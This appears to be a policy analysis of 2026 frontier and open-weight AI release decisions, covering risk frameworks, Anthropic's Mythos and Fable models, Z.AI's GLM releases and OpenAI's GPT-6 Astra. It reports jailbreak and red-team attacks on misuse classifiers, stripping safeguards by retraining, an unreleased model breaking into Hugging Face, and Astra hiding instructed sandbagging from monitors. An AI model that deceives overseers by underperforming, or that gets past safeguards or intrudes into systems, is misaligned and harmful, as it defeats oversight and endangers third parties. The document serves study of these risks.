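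Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can retrain a model with public tools on a single machine, and professional teams can rework it fully and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. The groups are most dangerous in combination, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and republish the result for everyone else. A model's size gives some protection because larger models need more hardware to run. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters and needs at least 217 GB to run, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). But someone without the hardware could still use an altered copy that another person hosts.

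A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together outpace what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement, so whether a model is acceptable could depend on how quickly a society repairs software. They don't say which society developers should consider when people everywhere can download the weights.

The formula given at the start shows why the trigger has to be lower for open weights. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt misuse and society can absorb two added successes. If 5% of them get past a closed model's safeguards, the model can raise the chance of success for each of those 50 people by at most 4 percentage points. If the weights are open and everyone gets past the safeguards, the limit is 0.2 points. If publication also doubles the number of people who try, the limit falls to 0.1 points.

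Tse and colleagues give no such figures. They say only that an open model, tested as released, should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. This is partly because an adversary could make the model more capable through further training. A developer that has already tested a retrained version shouldn't lower the threshold again for that reason, but it still needs a lower threshold than for a closed model because it can't monitor or ban users.

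The framework is too lenient about closed models. It lets a developer assess a closed model as deployed, with its refusals and monitoring working. As the first section explained, this test doesn't show what an attacker with a jailbreak could get from the model.

### Tests and zones

Before training, developers should estimate the "safety gap", the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow, so choosing a larger model also increases the dangerous capability that would be exposed if the safeguards failed.

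Before release, developers should simulate tampering, including malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider this necessary for open-weight models and want auditors to have full access to the model's weights and internal states. Developers should also check whether the safeguards still work after other common changes, such as compressing the model or merging it with another. If the training data, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially, they should repeat the affected tests.

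The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified checks. The best closed models are a questionable baseline for misuse, because an attacker who cannot access them or get past their safeguards gains a great deal from an open model that is somewhat weaker but better than every other open one. Developers should also compare their model with what attackers can already use.

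The results place a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously retrained versions. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer can host the model while it evaluates a release of the weights, give access to vetted researchers and auditors, or release in stages.
- **Red:** the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends the release. If it discovers the problem after publication, hosting platforms and others have to limit the damage.

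The yellow zone is the difficult one because an open model keeps few of its safeguards once its weights are published. Staging the release only delays publication. The delay makes publication safer if the developer uses it to add a safeguard that survives retraining, or if defenders use it to repair their systems. Tse and colleagues tell developers to keep reducing risk until it is acceptable, but they don't say how much reduction is enough.

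Tse and colleagues regard filtering the training data as one of the most durable safeguards, though not a complete one. Cyber skill is a hard case for filtering. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from a model's training, yet the model scored only a few points below Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. Tse and colleagues also suggest supplying removable filters with the weights, which would at least help prevent accidental misuse.

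After release, platforms such as Hugging Face would do much of the work, and could check users' identities and monitor use. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on the original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy. They leave open who is responsible if someone alters a published model to do harm.

### Z.AI's own releases

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. It said the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected and it needed time to test and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of staging because vetted security partners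 tested the model first.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 before the framework, and on the public evidence the release does not meet all of the framework's requirements. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), compares the model's cyber scores with those of closed models but reports no test of a maliciously retrained version and no risk threshold. Anthropic, a competitor, later found that it could alter the model to weaken its refusals and that the altered model still performed most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the unaltered model refused none of the offensive tasks set by the security firm Irregular. Two weeks of strengthening therefore seem to have given little protection against misuse.

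Z.AI had also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It can enforce that on its own service, but not on downloaded copies. The licence also requires providers with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. That gives Z.AI some influence over large hosting companies, but a criminal group has no reason to comply.

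Z.AI announced GLM-5.4, its first flagship model after GLM-5.3, on 23 November. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026) reports that customers can use it through Z.AI's subscriptions and chat service, and that the company will publish the weights once it has completed its safety measures. Xataka adds that Z.AI has given no date for publishing them, and suggests that the company also wants people to pay for access. Hosting a model while evaluating its weights is one of the yellow-zone options, but neither outlet reports that Z.AI has assigned GLM-5.4 to a zone or tested an altered version. The launch is consistent with the framework but doesn't show that Z.AI applied it, because a developer that wants more subscribers might do the same thing as a cautious one. Published test results would help outsiders tell which motive explains the launch.

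### A stricter proposal for tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a similar system but puts a heavier burden of proof on the developer. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, an approach similar to how medical databases such as UK Biobank vet applicants. Others could experiment in a sandbox that hides the weights. Developers should not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely, and the researchers accept that some models may never fit a safe open tier.

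Tse and colleagues, by contrast, ask each developer to weigh the added risks against the added benefits, and expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. This flexibility is a problem when the weights are open, because one permissive developer is enough to make a capability available everywhere. The Brussels proposal would have government AI safety institutes lead the work on common thresholds, which would reduce the problem if countries adopted them. Under its researcher tier, however, every approved download creates another place from which the weights could leak.

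*Beyond the Binary* also surveys what developers were doing. It came out in February 2026, but its text dates from July 2025. By then, Meta had published the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and the French company Mistral had published only guidance on moderating requests. The survey also contrasts Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 with the open release of DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the contrast is stronger evidence that policies were inconsistent than that R1 was dangerous. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and Z.AI's delay came later, but neither established a common standard.

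### What openness gives, and what it makes permanent

Some of the strongest arguments for open weights come from people who defend computer systems. The Standard reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to defend itself. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that, by Z.AI's own count, GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. A small team that maintains free software is unlikely to be on a closed developer's list of trusted users, but with an open model it can search for such flaws without asking anyone for access.

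Open weights also let an organisation keep its data on its own machines and keep using a model that no supplier can change or discontinue. Researchers can inspect the model's internal workings and check the developer's claims. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower costs also let attackers afford more attempts.

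Running the model privately also shifts responsibility for safeguards to whoever runs it. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations may have to supply the controls that a closed provider would otherwise handle. A bank may do this well, but a group that wants to attack the bank will leave the controls out.

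The main argument for waiting is that a developer who holds back a model's weights can still release them later, but cannot recall them after release. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month and listed 37 compressed versions. Even if many downloads are repeats, Z.AI could not recall the model. Waiting a month means losing a month of benefits, whereas a mistaken release gives attackers the capability for as long as it remains useful to them. This argument is strongest for a model well ahead of other open ones.

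Developers can also delay a release without keeping the model closed permanently. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting US companies cooperate on security without risking antitrust penalties if they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The think tank's main concern is competition with China, but defenders would also know roughly when to expect the next increase in open capability.

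### How long withholding can buy

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try to optimise their performance.

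The gap varies by task. Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its US counterpart, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models gained it on an average of 20 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cited the browser result to suggest that the alarm over open models might exceed the threat.

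Tests of GLM-5.3 weaken that suggestion. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, the model produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, so by this measure its decision kept a similar capability out of general circulation for four to five months. Anthropic has an interest in warning about open rivals, but NIST also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times. The gap looks wider on longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

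Withholding a model may delay open models by more than these lags, because most of the closed models in the comparisons were already available to customers. A rival can train a model on the outputs of a public one, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. If distillation is a large part of why open models catch up so quickly, keeping a closed model from the public should slow them. GLM-5.3's result against Mythos Preview is some evidence against a large effect, though it comes from a single benchmark.

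Four months is long enough to patch a browser that updates itself, but not to replace industrial equipment that nobody can update. Open developers can add to the delay by holding back their weights, but Z.AI's two-week wait lengthened a four-month lag by only about 12%. A longer wait would work only if other leading open developers also held back. If Z.AI kept the weights of GLM-5.4 private for three months but Moonshot published an equally capable model after one month, attackers would have to wait only one month.

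## Claude Mythos in 2026: withheld, then released with two levels of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations that defend widely used software, through Project Glasswing. In June it released a successor in two forms, one for everybody and one for vetted users. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough.

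### April: a model for defenders only

OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of what people might do with it, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws in real software. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw.

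Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in turning flaws into working attacks. In tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic reported these figures itself and benefited from the attention. But outsiders can check a software flaw once its maintainers have repaired it, which was not possible with the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2.

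Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models includes independent evidence from the UK AI Security Institute. On the institute's cyber ranges, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. It completed an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten, which no other model had managed. On a third range, which added basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine, no model finished, though one reached step 21 of 23.

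The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company network once it was inside. The institute's test ranges had no defenders who responded to alarms, and it gave the model a starting point and a goal. The results are therefore strong evidence about weakly defended networks but much weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a way to give defenders "a head start". The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access to check critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* quotes the company's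 reasoning that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

The main difficulty with this argument appears in the same announcement, where Anthropic wrote that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, but that AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months. Judging by Anthropic's later tests of GLM-5.3, the head start lasted four to five months. A model can report thousands of flaws in that time, but people still have to check each report, write a repair and persuade users to install it. The head start was therefore most valuable if partners repaired the most dangerous flaws first.

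### June: one model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Anyone | Glasswing partners, with selected biology researchers to follow |
| Cybersecurity requests | Classifiers divert them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 | Glasswing partners get the full model's answer |
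| Biology and chemistry requests | Classifiers divert most of them to Opus 4.8 | Approved biologists get the full model's answer |
| Data retention | 30 days | 30 days |

"Mythos 5" thus covers two arrangements. Anthropic planned to lift only the biology and chemistry safeguards for biologists, so someone who stole a biologist's account would still face the cyber classifiers.

The cyber safeguard works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the safeguard blocks or allows the conversation based on both results. When a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Other classifiers check for distillation and attempts to use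 Fable 5 to build competing frontier models.

The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model, so Anthropic could make the classifiers strict. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early figures, but the effect varies widely between users. A novelist might never see the fallback, while a vaccine researcher would get the older model for most questions in their own field.

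### What Mythos 5 could do without safeguards

Anthropic measured cyber capability on Mythos 5 with all safeguards turned off. Fable 5 routes cyber tasks to Opus 4.8, so testing Fable 5 would have revealed little about the new model.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finds a flaw in patched software and uses it to write to memory, or better | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
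| ExploitBench: average number of 16 markers of progress towards full control | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147: produces a complete working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as the Mythos models at reproducing a known flaw but far worse at exploiting one. A developer could in principle use that difference to block only exploitation and leave flaw-finding open to everyone. Anthropic instead designed its classifiers to block exploitation, the other steps of a cyberattack, and requests that could serve either defence or attack, such as searches for vulnerabilities.

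The tests also leave out some of the difficulty of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. In ExploitBench, the model received both the flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the fix, so the score mainly measures what an attacker could do to people who are slow to update. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 matched Mythos Preview on the company network but did not complete the industrial one.

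Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, because the upper tier requires a model to carry out whole operations by itself and develop new kinds of attack. It then added the classifiers anyway, so the formal threshold did not determine the safeguards. A developer that did only what its tiers required might have released the model with fewer safeguards.

In biology, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. The difficult decision was whether it had also reached CB-2, the threshold for new ones. The most worrying evidence came from a harmless exercise in planning a defence against an engineered strain of rice blast, a crop disease. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to produce a plan. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Two of the other three outperformed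 every team with specialists, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion. Every team had the model, so the exercise does not measure how much it helped them, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers also found that the model rarely produced original ideas and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them.

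Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could materially improve a well-funded expert team's chances. As with Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, the company responded to an uncertain result by adding safeguards, in this case the wider biology classifiers on Fable 5.

Those classifiers don't protect against theft, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

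### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic did not expect the cyber classifiers to be unbreakable. It wanted them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to repair them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. Before the release, several groups tried to break them:

- The UK institute found a jailbreak for single cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably complete a long one.
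- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, exploited a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Adapting its method to the launch version took five days.
- An automated attacker, which could restart whenever the classifiers blocked it, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.
- A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates at around 1,000 hours of work. It produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on single tasks.

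The bounty is less reassuring than its size suggests. The public part used Opus 4.8 with similar classifiers instead of Fable 5, and participants could not run automated attacks through the API. In the private part, people attacked Fable 5 but made only about 2,000 attempts. The UK institute's result matters more because the institute had access to the final safeguards and was still making progress against them when the model came out. Anthropic's case for release therefore relied heavily on noticing and fixing jailbreaks afterwards, which is why it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

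### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Fortune (2026), the administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models.

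The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was harmless in practice. The company found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

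This is a marginal-risk argument, and it holds if the tests were right, because an attacker gains nothing from tricking Fable 5 into doing what other models do when asked. Anthropic also explained that such bypasses were likely because it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A user could therefore get past them without reaching anything dangerous. A stricter classifier gives people more opportunities to report a "jailbreak", so the number of reports is a poor measure of how safe the model is.

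The government still had reason to worry, because a narrow bypass can lead to a broad one, and the UK institute had gone from single questions to multi-step attacks in about two days. Most of the public technical detail also comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product to be available again. Anthropic says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

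Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

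The order also cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5, interrupting the work this restricted version was meant to support, although the concern was about the public version. Fortune reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access after two weeks, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners at the end of June.

Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

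1. How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it work for?
3. How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. The scale would be more useful to governments if someone other than the developer did the scoring, because answering the first question requires testing rival models and the answer can determine whether a product stays on sale.

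### Who gets to be a trusted defender

With trusted access, developers try to solve the dual-use problem by judging the person instead of the request. A contract can establish that someone looking for flaws in a bank's software works for the bank, which can't be determined by running a classifier on the request.

Who does the vetting matters a great deal. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself, and most of the named partners are very large. Their repairs protect everyone who uses their software, so a small hospital benefits without access to the model. But the hospital cannot use Mythos to check its own old or custom-built systems. Independent researchers cannot use it either, nor can volunteers who maintain little-known programs that much of the internet relies on. In June, defenders outside the United States also faced the risk that a government could cut off their access.

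OpenAI objected to this approach a week after Glasswing began. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests, to the highest tiers of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The full programme included thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. According to The Standard, OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and wanted automated and more objective checks to identify trustworthy users.

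OpenAI is right that a company cannot know every legitimate defender, and publishing criteria is fairer than choosing whom to invite. But OpenAI still writes the criteria and decides what each tier receives, so the decision remains centralized even if software carries it out. The two companies were also probably not sharing equally dangerous models, and wide access is easier to justify for a weaker one. On ExploitBench, even the later GPT-5.5 reached fewer than half as many markers as Mythos Preview.

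Wider access also means more accounts that somebody could steal or misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each trusted user has a 0.1% chance a year of being breached or turning malicious, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 5% with 50 users and about 95% with 3,000. A large organisation may have hundreds of employees with access, so 50 partners could mean far more than 50 users.

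A breach of this kind is serious because the usual filters are off, so an intruder using a Glasswing partner's account would have the full cyber capability of Mythos 5 until somebody noticed. The developer still holds the weights and could close the account, and the 30 days of stored traffic would help it work out what the intruder had done. It could do much less about a leak of results, because someone who stole a partner's list of unrepaired flaws wouldn't need the model to exploit them. Partners therefore need to protect the model's findings as carefully as their passwords, and to report flaws quickly so that a stolen list soon becomes useless.

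The two approaches have since moved closer together. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic said it would let cybersecurity organisations apply for access more systematically, in consultation with the US government. Anthropic repeated the two-level release on 1 September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On 30 September, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Restricted first access had been an exception, but within six months three leading developers had used it.

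### November: a pause because the classifiers fell short

Amodei disclosed the pause on 30 November in an essay that also proposed federal legislation. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and delayed some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required.

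The six-week delay in Johnson's headline and opening paragraphs applied to the start of training for the next model, though Johnson connects it to this pause. WPXI, which carried the Associated Press report, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describe it as a delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

| What Anthropic held back | Reason | How long |
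|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard it wanted | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date in the quoted passage |
| Pretraining of the next model | Time to secure the weights and improve alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

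Only the first is a decision about misuse by the public. It is also the clearest example so far of a developer that had a capability but withheld it because its safeguards were inadequate. A more capable model needs stronger safeguards to keep the risk the same, and Anthropic judged that its classifiers had not improved enough.

Amodei gave no figure for the standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far the classifiers fell short or when they would be good enough. His wording covers only general release, so vetted users could keep their access. Anthropic could therefore return to its April arrangement, giving a new model to selected defenders but not to the public.

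### Leaving the strongest models with their makers

A developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published in mid-2026, argues that this may be more dangerous than releasing the model. By its account, Anthropic first deployed a version of Mythos internally on 24 February. If a company's best model helps build the next one, a misaligned model could pass its goals to its successors before anyone outside has studied it. A small group could also gain great power from capabilities that nobody else has. Public release shows the rest of society what AI can do and gives outside researchers better models to study and work with.

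The essay recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Programmes like Glasswing probably don't help much, according to the essay, because society learns only a small part of what it would learn from a full release when access is limited to a list of partners. The essay argues that Mythos-level models posed little risk of a global catastrophe, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

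One reply is that misuse does not have to cause a global catastrophe to justify a delay. A model that writes working browser exploits in most attempts could seriously damage hospitals and banks without coming close to threatening civilisation. The essay accepts that delay reduces misuse in the short term, but predicts that the benefit will fade as capabilities spread. Its argument against delay is therefore weakest when the delay is short and defenders use it well, which is how Anthropic presented Glasswing.

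Public release can also speed up the race that the essay warns about, since rivals can use a released model for their own research or train on its answers. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of its position. Fable 5's classifiers against distillation and frontier AI development are an attempt to limit this effect, and the essay mentions Anthropic's efforts of this kind as a possible remedy.

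Fable 5 is a partial answer because it gave the public most of a Mythos-class model's abilities, though Anthropic withheld those in cybersecurity and biology. People could see how well it programmed, reasoned and worked on its own, but independent researchers in cybersecurity and biology still had to be accepted as trusted users to test the abilities that had caused the alarm.

Amodei has presented the wait as a sacrifice. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June. In October he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. That commercial loss does not answer the objection, because Anthropic's own researchers could use the models throughout. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving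 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

The November measures come closer to what the essay recommends, since they slow training and internal use as well as release. Lotz reports that Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei described this as a small first step, which fits the dates for Mythos. Anthropic's staff had the model for 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, and a 14-day wait would have reduced that to 13 weeks.

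## GPT-6 Astra in 2026: the first model past OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. Four weeks earlier, it had been unsure whether Astra reached that level. The decision was the first test of OpenAI's rule to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the necessary safeguards.

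### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

OpenAI had already slowed its research when the question about Astra came up. In July, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, though Astra was not involved. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet, and let them resume only under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the models it planned to release.

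| 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Some Astra training and testing continues under the new controls. Many other runs stay paused, as does the largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 28 August | | Restarts that large run, which is for future versions of Astra |
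| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Still holds back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | | Begins the release and publishes the system card |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. That is true of the 7 August measures. But the two-week training pause was a response to the break-in, as OpenAI says, so it is weak evidence that the Critical rule stopped anything.

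### The evidence of capability

OpenAI's first benchmark was ExploitBench, the set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Anthropic had used to test Mythos 5. A model gets full credit for a flaw if it exploits the flaw to run arbitrary code in any of five attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

The perfect score is less informative because Astra's training data may have described these flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different historical flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 high-severity flaws in the same engine that were made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained full control far more often than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating much less text. It also found two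 unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

On ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges, a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack and gets nothing for partial progress. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Other tests compared it directly with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: work out what a program does without its source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
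| Sandbox Bench: break software similar to parts of OpenAI's own internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The security firm Irregular ran the last two. It also estimated that each success would cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol if both models were priced the same for the same amount of text.

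The expert assessments came closest to the wording of the threshold, which requires a model to work "without human intervention". OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of a widely used browser. The specialists then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the core of an operating system and use one to gain higher privileges.

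Whether this amounts to Critical depends on how one reads the definition. Meeting either of two conditions is enough, and one is that a model can develop attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The specialists tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw successes against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases but none against fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have argued from this evidence that Astra was still at the High level, but it chose the stricter rating, which fits its practice of treating test results as a lower bound on capability.

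High scores are also more reliable evidence than low ones, because a model can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests and hide that it was doing so, the model's reasoning revealed this in fewer than 11% of the relevant answers on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, while GPT-5.6 Sol's revealed it nearly every time. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Nothing suggests that Astra did this uninstructed, but the finding weakens the ratings that rest on low scores. In biology, for example, OpenAI rated Astra High rather than Critical because it fell short on all four of the current tests for Critical.

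### What a 91.5% refusal rate means for someone who can retry

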